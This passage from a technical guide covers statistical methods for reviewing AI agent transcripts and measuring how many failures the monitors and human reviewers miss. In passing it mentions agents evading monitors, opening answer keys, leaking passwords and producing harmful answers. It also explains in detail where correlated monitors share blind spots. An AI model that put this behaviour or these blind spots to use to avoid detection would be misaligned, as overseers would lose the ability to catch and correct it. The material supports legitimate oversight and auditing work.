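ρ can be small even when most failures come from one user. If seven of the ten failures came from one user with 100 transcripts and the other three from different users, ρ would be only about 0.04, because most of that user's transcripts are still harmless. But if reviewers read whole clusters of 100, the design effect would be about 5, so they should calculate it before dismissing a small correlation. They should also estimate ρ separately for each way of grouping, because failures may clump strongly by user and hardly at all by date.

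Pool verdicts can also be used to estimate ρ. At a given failure rate, fewer positive pools mean stronger clumping. For the pools of eight that Barak and colleagues describe, the beta-binomial model gives a ρ of about 0.12, although weekly changes in infection rates contributed to this. The method needs many positive pools, and the hospital had 1,367. A team with three or four positive pools could instead measure the correlation of a more common problem, such as overselling, and use it as a rough guide, but only if the common and rare problems have similar causes.

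Reviewers can't estimate ρ from a review that found no failures. They can instead count each cluster as a single read, which won't overstate their confidence whatever the correlation is. If they read 20 transcripts from each of 100 clusters and all were harmless, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

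## Dividing a limited number of reads

Many developers run a monitor that scores each transcript by how suspicious it looks. Reviewers can then read from the highest score down until they run out of reads. With a good monitor, this finds far more failures than random reading, but reviewers learn nothing about the transcripts with low scores. To learn about those, they have to set aside some reads for a random sample.

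### Flagged transcripts and a random remainder

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, and these include eight of the ten failures. Reviewers use 1,000 of their 2,000 reads on the flagged transcripts and the other 1,000 on a random sample of the remaining 99,000. If they recognise every failure they read, they find the eight flagged ones. The sample covers about 1% of the remaining transcripts, so it has about a 2% chance of including at least one of the other two failures.

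The draw will therefore almost certainly contain no failures. By the rule of three, the reviewers can then be 95% confident after 1,000 reads that fewer than 0.3% of the remaining transcripts are failures, which still allows for about 300. They have actually found 80% of all failures, but from their own data they can't rule out that they found only eight of about 300, or less than 3%.

Reviewers would probably find more failures by continuing down the monitor's list than by reading a random sample. If the next 1,000 transcripts on the list are ten times as likely to be failures as the average unflagged one, reviewers have about a 19% chance of finding at least one more failure by reading them. The random sample is worthwhile only because it provides evidence about the 98,000 transcripts that nobody reads.

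Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from inside a selected set can't establish any useful limit on what the selection missed. Two collections of transcripts could have identical flagged transcripts, while one has no failures elsewhere and the other has 5,000. Reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts would get the same results from both, however carefully they read.

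Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that no valid audit can do this check with far fewer reads than a simple random draw. To rule out m missed items among N₀ excluded ones when none were in fact missed, auditors must read on the order of N₀/m of the excluded items, even if they choose each item based on the previous ones and also read the whole selected set. The table shows how many clean reads the 99,000 unflagged transcripts would require at 95% confidence.

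| Missed failures to rule out | Clean random reads needed |
|---|---|
| 300 or more | about 980 |
| 100 or more | about 2,900 |
| 30 or more | about 9,400 |
| 10 or more | about 25,600 |
| 3 or more | about 62,500 |

Reviewers who have found eight failures can claim to have found at least 80% of all failures only if they rule out three or more misses. That would take 62,500 reads with no failures, and because two failures remain unfound, a draw of that size would miss both only about 14% of the time. With a budget of 2,000 reads, a developer can report how many failures its reviewers found and how many more there could be, but it can't credibly claim that they found nearly all of them.

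Percentages can hide this. The 0.3% in "We missed fewer than 0.3% of transcripts" is thirty times the true failure rate, even though the statement sounds reassuring. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar example, in which 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of all items, which guarantees only that the search found at least half of the relevant items.

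Their guarantees also require reviewers to finalize the selection and the audit rule before looking at the audit's results. If reviewers lower the monitor's threshold because of a failure in the random draw, they need a fresh draw to check the new threshold.

### Weighting unequal reads

To estimate a failure rate from these reads, reviewers can weight each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Mohl and colleagues did. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) traces this method, called inverse-probability weighting, to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work. In the example, reviewers read every flagged transcript and one in 99 of the others, so a failure counts once if its transcript was flagged and 99 times if it wasn't.

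If the random draw contains one failure, the estimated total is

8 × 1 + 1 × 99 = 107,

or a failure rate of 0.107%. Without the weights, nine failures in 2,000 reads would suggest a rate of 0.45%, more than four times as high. If the draw contains no failures, the estimate is eight.

Across possible draws, the estimate averages exactly ten, the true number, but no single draw gives ten. About 98% of draws give eight, and nearly all the others give 107. Weighting removes the bias but leaves much chance variation, so reviewers should always report an upper bound next to the estimate. The method also fails if some transcripts have no chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody samples.

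### Allocating reads across strata

Statisticians call groups like the flagged and unflagged transcripts strata. The best way to divide reads between them depends on whether reviewers want to find failures or estimate how many there are.

For an estimate, suppose stratum h contains N_h transcripts with failure rate p_h, and reviewers read n_h of them at random. Apart from a small correction for sampling without replacement, the stratum adds N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h to the variance of the estimated total. One more read lowers this by about N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². The division is best when an extra read helps equally in every stratum, which means that

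n_h is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

This rule is known as Neyman allocation. If a read in one stratum takes c times as long as elsewhere, that stratum's share of the reads is smaller by a factor of √c. For example, if long agent runs took four times as long to read, reviewers would sample them at half the usual rate.

In the example, N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is about 89 for the flagged transcripts and about 445 for the others, so the rule gives only a sixth of the reads to the flagged ones. The table compares this split with two other ways to use 2,000 reads.

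| Division of reads | Failures read, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random from the whole stock | 0.2 | 22 |
| 1,000 flagged, 1,000 others | 8.0 | 14 |
| 333 flagged, 1,667 others | 2.7 | 12 |

With Neyman allocation, reviewers would miss five more failures and get only a slightly better estimate, whose standard deviation of 12 is still larger than the true total of ten. Reading every flagged transcript is the better choice here. The rule is more useful for common problems such as overselling, where 2,000 reads can produce a precise estimate.

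It also requires failure rates that reviewers don't know in advance. If they estimate these from a small pilot and find no failures in the unflagged stratum, the formula gives that stratum no further reads, and they will never discover the mistake. If they instead assume the upper bound of 0.3%, it gives the unflagged stratum 98% of the reads. It is safer to set a minimum for each stratum and use the formula only for the reads left over. (If reviewers draw whole clusters from a stratum instead of single transcripts, they also have to allow for the design effect.)

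### How many human ratings a model saves

A model's verdicts can also enter the estimate directly. In Kim's design, a model rates all N items and people rate a random n of them. Analysts start from the average of the model's ratings, then correct it with the differences between human and model ratings, weighted by the inverse of each item's chance of selection:

estimate = [sum of all model ratings + sum of (human − model)/π over the items people rated] / N,

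where π is that chance. A bad model makes the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it, because the researchers set π themselves and so know it exactly.

The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and the values that the model's ratings predict for them. If n* human ratings alone would be precise enough, Kim's variance formula implies that people have to rate

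n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

items. Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough, and with 400 model ratings, 100 are enough. However many items the model rates, n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this case.

Kim also considers judges that are more reliable on some items than on others. With 500 items at an R² of 0.8 and 500 at 0.3, the best division is 33 human ratings in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. A poor division of 150 and 45 takes more than twice as many ratings for similar precision. But rating the same share of each group would take only about 101, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a bad design. Kim finds that the best division saves at most 12.9% over equal shares when the two groups differ greatly in R², and barely 2% when they differ moderately.

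These results are encouraging for quality ratings, where good and bad answers are both common, but much less so for rare failures. The monitor in the example catches 80% of failures and flags only about 1% of harmless transcripts, yet its R² is about 0.006 because 992 of its 1,000 flags are wrong. By Kim's formula, it would save about 12 of 2,000 randomly chosen human reads. Even that saving depends on analysts first converting each flag into a probability of failure, here 0.8%. If they counted every flag as a failure in the formula, the standard deviation of the estimated number of failures would rise from 22 to about 220.

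*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends against using a judge if its squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2. For this kind of estimate, that advice would rule out a monitor that is very useful for choosing what to read. The paper also recommends drawing the human-rated sample at random and tuning the judge on separate data.

Kim's method has limits even where R² is high. Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings. The method also treats human ratings as correct, so it doesn't account for failures that readers overlook.

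### Reading in rounds

Reviewers can read transcripts in rounds, using the labels from each round to choose which to read next. Lawyers do this in technology-assisted review, where they search huge collections of emails for documents that they must give to the other side. They often start with one relevant document. Software trains a classifier on the labels so far and ranks the unread documents. The lawyers label the highest-ranked ones, and the software retrains for the next round.

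A safety team could work the same way. If a reviewer confirms that an agent opened an answer key, the next round could include the transcripts most similar to that one. In the earlier case where seven of the ten failures are of one kind, finding the first of the seven may lead reviewers to the other six. It won't help them find the three failures that resemble no other, and those may rank lower as the classifier learns to recognise the common kind. This is another reason to keep some random reads in every round.

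Smaller rounds let reviewers act sooner on what they have learned. A typical round in legal review is 200 documents, according to *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (2021). A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need four weeks for a round of that size, and nothing it found in that time would affect which transcripts it read until the next round. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) starts with a single document and makes each round about 10% larger than the last. This gives about 18 rounds in the first 200 reads, when each label improves the classifier most, and about 38 rounds in 2,000 reads. The rounds grow to save computing time, because the software has to rescore the whole collection after each one. Computing time matters less for a small classifier than for a monitor that has to reread every transcript.

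Round size also affects the decision to stop. Reviewers usually consider stopping only at the end of a round, so if rounds grow as the review goes on, they have fewer chances to stop late in the review, as *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) points out. *Impact of Batch Size on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2018) found that stopping methods performed worse with larger rounds, and that slower learning explained only part of the decline. Basing the decision on fewer past rounds reduced this effect.

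### Stopping rules from legal review

Some legal teams stop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the cost predictable but ignores what they find. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a rule of stopping after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found. The 2,399 comes from an old calculation of how many random documents are needed to estimate the share of relevant ones to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In the running example, two percentage points would amount to almost 2,000 failures.

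The share in that calculation was elusion, the proportion of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set and measure elusion by reading a random sample of them. According to the law firm Sidley, the null set includes documents that matched no search term as well as those that reviewers judged irrelevant.

One such test arose in a patent dispute, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*. According to the decision on FindLaw, one party sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of apparently 590,706 and found two that it should have handed over. At that rate, the whole null set would contain about 490 such documents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60 to 1,800. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the party had already found. Elusion alone is not enough to judge this, because it is low whenever relevant documents are rare. In the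 running example, elusion would be about 0.002% after reviewers had read the flagged transcripts, and only 0.01% if they had read nothing.

A check of the null set can also make a review look more complete than it is, because a sample of unread transcripts can't find failures that people read and cleared. In the running example, with a reader sensitivity of 0.8, readers would wrongly clear between one and two of the eight flagged failures. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed.

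Many legal teams repeat the check until they pass. If the sample contains a relevant document, they use it to retrain the classifier, read some more, and draw another sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this is biased, because every new sample is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the unread transcripts contain 300 failures. A sample of 1,000 will include none of them about 5% of the time, which is the error rate reviewers accept when they claim 95% confidence. If they draw up to five such samples and stop at the first one with no failures, they pass about 22% of the time, assuming the reading in between removes few failures.

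The same bias arises when reviewers keep checking an estimate and stop as soon as it reaches their target. Suppose they want to find half of the relevant documents, and they have a random sample of ten relevant ones. If they stop when the review has found five of those ten, they will have found only about 45% of all relevant documents on average, according to Lewis and colleagues' formula.

Lewis and colleagues give a rule that avoids this. Before the review, people label a random sample until it contains a fixed number of relevant documents. The review then continues until it has independently found a certain number of these, also fixed in advance. For 95% confidence that it has found at least 80% of all relevant documents, the review must find 14 out of 14, 28 out of 30, or 135 out of 158. Finding all 14 is enough because a review that had found less than 80% of the relevant documents would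 include all 14 with a probability of at most 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

A larger sample often reduces the total work of a review, because the team can stop without finding the last documents, which are the hardest to find. In one of nine test categories, the longest of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with 14 known documents as with 30.

The rule cannot be used for failures as rare as those in the running example. Reviewers reading at random would need about 10,000 reads to find one failure, and the whole stock contains fewer than 14. At a failure rate of 2%, they would find 14 failures in about 700 reads, so the rule could work for severe monitor evasion in coding sessions.

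Legal and safety reviewers also have different reasons to stop. Lewis and colleagues point out that a litigant who must hand over 80% of the relevant documents does not want to hand over 90%. A developer, by contrast, benefits from every additional failure it finds. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that US federal courts have seldom said what counts as a successful search. They recommend that lawyers define completion before the review starts, which is sensible for safety teams too.

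Recent work on scientific literature reviews drops the target share. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once there is enough evidence for the decision at hand, because a fixed target can force people to keep reading after the answer is settled. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also weighs the cost of further screening against its value for that decision. For example, if a developer is deciding whether to postpone a release, one confirmed break-in may be enough to stop reading.

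### Audits that can stop at any time

These rules assume an orderly audit, but many auditors read a few transcripts, follow a hunch, and stop when the result seems clear. Ordinary significance tests are then invalid, because someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually get a significant result by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that remains valid however the auditor chooses cases and whenever they stop.

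The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the system has no weak spot. A weak spot is a sufficiently large subgroup of cases in which the system's success rate falls below a threshold. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. In each round, they choose a subgroup, draw a random case from it, and bet that the system will fail on it. If the claim is true, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches 20 units can therefore stop and reject the claim, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

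For example, suppose the system should succeed at least 90% of the time and the auditor bets that the true rate is 70%. A failure multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and a success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Three failures in a row raise it to 27, which is enough to stop. Six failures and ten successes, in any order, raise it to about 59. If the system succeeds 90% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, or 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average.

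Passing the audit requires a separate test. The system passes if the results refute the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a weak spot. The auditor has to set a minimum number of cases in advance, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no such test can be useful before that minimum is reached. A pass applies only to that auditor's strategy. It shows that the system has no weak spot only if the auditor would certainly have found one, given enough cases.

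In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak spot could reject the claim after 15 to 25 cases. Audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weak spot. Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model that extracted social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to draw more cases from the weak categories without knowing what the categories were.

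The method suits faults concentrated in a substantial part of the traffic, since the experiments counted only subgroups with at least 5% of all cases. In the stock of 100,000 transcripts, such a subgroup would have at least 5,000. Even if it contained all ten failures, at least 99.8% of its transcripts would be harmless, and the system would easily meet a 90% threshold. Auditors could look for smaller subgroups and require a much higher success rate, but they would need many more reads unless they already knew where to look.

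### Making failures more common before review

Developers who test a model, unlike reviewers of existing logs, can change how often failures occur. In importance sampling, they draw outputs from a different source in which failures are common, then weight those outputs to estimate the failure rate in the original model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately less safe version of the model as that source.

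They make this version by activation steering. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the two versions similar, they can mix in the original model's predictions at each word, or return to the original model after the first part of an answer. They choose the settings on a small subset of the prompts.

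Each harmful answer then counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer and q(x) is the probability that the less safe version would. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Together they count as 0.1 harmful answers, so the estimated rate is 0.1/500, or 0.02%. Testers would probably see no harmful answers in 500 from the original model.

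Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer to requests such as how to write a phishing email. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They checked their results against the ordinary samples and left out prompts that had produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts, so the accuracy of their estimates at much lower rates is less certain.

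The results also show why testers should send each request more than once. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% after an innocent-looking rewrite. An accurate rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate in actual use, unless testers also sample the many ways users might ask.

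The method requires access to the model's weights, and the less safe version must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. Testers also need to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues used language models for this. Their experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length first. In a long agent run, p(x)/q(x) is the product of the ratios for every word the agent writes, so a few runs could easily dominate the estimate.

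Testers can also change the inputs instead of the model. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes earlier experiments that sampled inputs more likely to trigger a chosen output, then weighted the results in the same way. In very small models, this gave better estimates than ordinary sampling for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The method can't work unless testers can find an input that triggers the failure.

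A later method avoids the weights. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version in different proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extend the trend to estimate the original model's rate. They could identify which requests the model would obey at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling could, with up to 30 times fewer samples. The method also beat importance sampling, although the version they tested sampled directly from the less safe model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use. They tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and warn that the trend may not hold elsewhere.

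Changing how a model generates its outputs cannot make failures more common in logs that already exist. The stock of 100,000 transcripts still contains ten failures, and reviewers can change only the probability that they read each transcript. Weighting by p(x)/q(x) corrects for a change in how outputs are generated, so it does not apply to these logs. Developers can still use deliberately generated failures to improve the monitor that ranks the logs, if the real failures look similar.

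## What a second check adds, and how to measure what is missed

A developer whose monitor misses too many failures can run a second monitor over the same transcripts. If each monitor independently misses 30% of failures, only 9% get past both. The same calculation applies to a second verdict on a pool. But checkers tend to miss the same failures, which means the second check adds much less.

### How correlation limits a second check

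If two checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss a failure with probability

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Here r measures how alike two checkers' mistakes are on the same transcript, unlike the earlier ρ, which measured how alike two transcripts from one cluster are. If both miss rates are 0.3 and r = 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss a failure is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. Of the ten failures in the stock of 100,000, one monitor finds seven on average, two independent monitors find 9.1, and two monitors with r = 0.5 find about eight.

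The benefit of a third or tenth check depends on why the misses are correlated. The table shows the chance that every check misses a failure, under three assumptions. In the third column, failures range smoothly from easy to catch to hard to catch, as in the beta-binomial model used earlier for clusters. In the last column, 17.6% of failures get past every check, and each check catches 85% of the rest. Both of these columns have r = 0.5 between any two checks.

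| Checks | Independent misses | Failures range from easy to hard | Some failures fool every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.0% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.6% | 17.6% |

Correlation between the monitors also reduces the extra reading. Suppose each monitor has a false alarm rate of 1%, and people read everything that either monitor flags. A second, independent monitor adds about 990 harmless transcripts and 2.1 failures. If both the misses and the false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor adds about 495 harmless transcripts and 1.05 failures. Correlation therefore limits how many failures the second monitor can add, but each one still takes about 470 reads to find.

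### Shared errors among language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

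Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The link with accuracy appeared again in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

These percentages don't translate directly into r. A monitor can be wrong about a failure in only one way, by calling it harmless, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. What matters is how often they miss the same failures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer to this. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

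(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent monitors that each catch 70% of failures would give the same verdict on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of them. With r = 0.5, they agree on 79%, and the measure is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5, the same as r. For questions with several answers, the full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

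Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made mistakes only slightly more similar, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A developer that monitors an agent with a closely related model should therefore expect the monitor to miss some of the agent's mistakes.

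### Panels of judges

Newer studies examine how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. As with clustered reads, this number is the panel size divided by the design effect, except that ρ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge, for 1,000 short items, whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

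The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at this correlation any number of them would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

Kohli's panel consisted of models from 2025 and earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each judge picked the better answer in 400 pairs. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

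On 300 pairs from a dataset about the safety of answers, the correlation was 0.60. The three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. In the first test, it was 0.42 among recent models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two different prompts each, had a lower correlation of 0.21. The ten were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but they were much less accurate. The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between a recent large model and a small one.

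A weaker monitor can therefore be the better second check. If the first monitor misses 30% of failures, adding one that also misses 30% and has a correlation of 0.56 with the first leaves 20.8% missed by both. Adding one that misses 50% but has a correlation of only 0.07 with the first leaves 16.6%. These correlations come from comparisons of answers and may be quite different for rare failures in agent transcripts, so a developer would have to measure them on its own monitors. The weaker monitor might also raise more false alarms.

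The value of extra monitors also depends on how their verdicts are combined. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. In an exam, nobody can tell which of the 15 to believe. A review team doesn't have to choose, because it can send a transcript to a person whenever any monitor flags it. The majority-vote result therefore makes extra monitors look less useful than they would be to a team that can handle the additional false alarms.

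### Asking the same model again

A developer can also run the same model several times, since its answers vary by chance. Watts and Sokol (2026) tested this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, using a customer service chatbot that sometimes revealed a password. Six copies of an older model, GPT-3.5, checked each reply, and the system sent the reply only if at least four approved.

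Watts and Sokol first assumed that a checker was equally likely to approve any bad reply. On that assumption, they predicted that 2.2% of the approved replies would leak the password, but 3.2% did (confidence interval 2.3% to 4.5%). When they gave each bad reply its own approval rate, based on 50 checks per reply, they predicted 4.2%. In a second task, about a maths problem, both predictions were close to the result.

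The assumption matters far more when developers extrapolate to very low failure rates. For the chatbot, the simpler calculation estimated that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked reply, and the more careful one estimated 160 times. Even the more careful estimate is based on a sample of 11 bad replies. Another kind of leak that nearly always gets past the checkers could make up as much as 24% of all leaks and still not appear in a sample that small.

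Voting also did little to help judges catch omissions in clinical notes, which are hard for language models to spot. In their August 2026 study, Fox and colleagues asked the judges either once or eight times, combining the eight answers. The table shows how often a judge scored a note with a missing fact below the complete version, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the judge assessed | Form of the answer | Asked once | Asked eight times |
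|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Accuracy | Score from 0 to 10 | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score from 0 to 10 | 58.5% | 63.4% |

In practice a judge sees only one version of a note, and extra votes helped even less in that setting. With eight yes-or-no votes on accuracy and completeness, the judge flagged 42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones, compared with 40% and 32% with one vote. Rewording the question and letting an optimiser adjust it didn't produce a usable detector either, unless the new prompt changed the procedure.

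Checking the note against a list of facts from the consultation, the method described earlier, did help. A system that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. On ten notes where its verdict differed from that of the best ordinary judge, a physician agreed with the system every time. The physician was one of the paper's authors, and Fox works for a company that runs judges of this kind, so an outside replication would be useful. The method also failed when a second mention of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note.

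For agent transcripts, the equivalent is to list what the agent had to do, such as request a code review or ask before deleting files, and check each item. Asking a general question like "Did anything go wrong?" eight times would probably miss the same failures each time.

### People as the second check

People should make a better second check than another model if they miss different things, and Kohli's results suggest that they do. By the same formula, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the main dataset, against 2.2 for the models. However, this comparison is biased in people's favor because the annotators' majority answer defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

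A second reader also has to work without seeing the first verdict. Someone who knows that a monitor marked a transcript "probably harmless" is likely to read it with that in mind, which makes the two checks less independent.

Most reviewers, though, confirm or reject a monitor's flags instead of looking for what it missed. As with retested positive pools, a failure is then caught only if both checks detect it. If each has a sensitivity of 0.7, together they catch 49% of failures when their errors are independent and about 60% when the correlation is 0.5. Shared blind spots do less harm here because the reviewer usually recognises the failures that the monitor detects.

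People can still dismiss a monitor's correct flags. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments (the tasks on which it trains its models) as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Estimating failures from the overlap of two reviews

Two reviews of the same transcripts can be used to estimate roughly how many failures both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

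Suppose two teams search the stock of 100,000 transcripts, each with its own monitor and readers. One finds six failures, the other finds five, and four are the same. The first team found four of the second team's five, which suggests that its sensitivity is about 4/5. If six failures are 80% of the total, the total is

6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5.

Together the teams have found seven different failures, so by this estimate they have missed at most one. In fact they have missed three.

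The calculation assumes that the first team is as likely to find the failures the second team found as it is to find any others. This assumption is wrong if both teams tend to find the obvious failures. With ten failures and sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.5, independent teams would both find three of the same failures on average, and the estimate would be 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. A correlation of about 0.4 between their misses raises the average overlap to four and lowers the estimate to 7.5.

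Positive correlation always lowers the estimate in this way, and the error is largest when the monitors miss the most failures in common. For the two monitors that each miss 30% with r = 0.5, the estimate is about 8.2 failures, and together they have found about eight. The developer would conclude that almost none remained, when two were still in the stock. If neither monitor can detect some failures at all, the method estimates only the number of the others, because failures that neither can find do not affect the overlap.

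Chance matters too when there are so few failures. If the teams are independent and find six and five of the ten, the overlap can be anything from one to five:

| Shared failures | Probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30 |
| 2 | 24% | 15 |
| 3 | 48% | 10 |
| 4 | 24% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2% | 6 |

An overlap of four therefore does not prove that the teams share blind spots. The estimate can also be too high if the teams specialise. For instance, if one looks mainly for deception and the other for unauthorised access, they will find fewer of the same failures than independent teams would.

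Both teams also have to search the same transcripts, and the estimate covers only those. If they read only what a single monitor flagged, their overlap can't be used to estimate how many failures the monitor missed. When both reviews look for the same things, the estimate is most useful as a minimum. If it is well above the number found, failures almost certainly remain, but an estimate close to that number gives the developer little evidence about how many were missed.

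### Testing the whole review with seeded failures

Seeded failures avoid the main weakness of overlap estimates because the developer knows how many there are. If reviewers find 24 of 30 seeds, their sensitivity to failures like the seeds is about 80%. Seeding can also help keep reviewers alert.

Thirty seeds give only a rough measurement of sensitivity. If reviewers find all 30, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/30 by the rule of three, so they can conclude only that sensitivity is at least about 90%, at 95% confidence. If they find 27, that lower limit falls to about 76%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59, and for 99%, 299 out of 299.

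The seeds also have to differ. Thirty versions of the same attack mostly test whether the review recognises that attack. If the outcomes for every pair of seeds have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 seeds provide about as much information as two independent ones.

To test the whole review, the developer has to insert seeds where real transcripts enter and count those that people finally report as failures. Suppose 30 seeds fare like this:

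| Stage | Seeds left |
|---|---|
| Inserted among real transcripts | 30 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 27 |
| Kept by an automated filter | 21 |
| Read by a person | 18 |
| Reported as a failure | 16 |

The monitor's sensitivity is 90%, but the whole review's is 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 72%. The table also shows that the filter loses six seeds, more than any other stage, so it should be fixed first.

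End-to-end tests also catch faults unrelated to judgement. When Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers failed to cover its contractors' conversations, one setting had turned off both blocking and logging. According to the company's report, as quoted by The Next Web, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A few seeded requests sent through a contractor's account would have revealed this, but a laboratory test of the classifier would not have.

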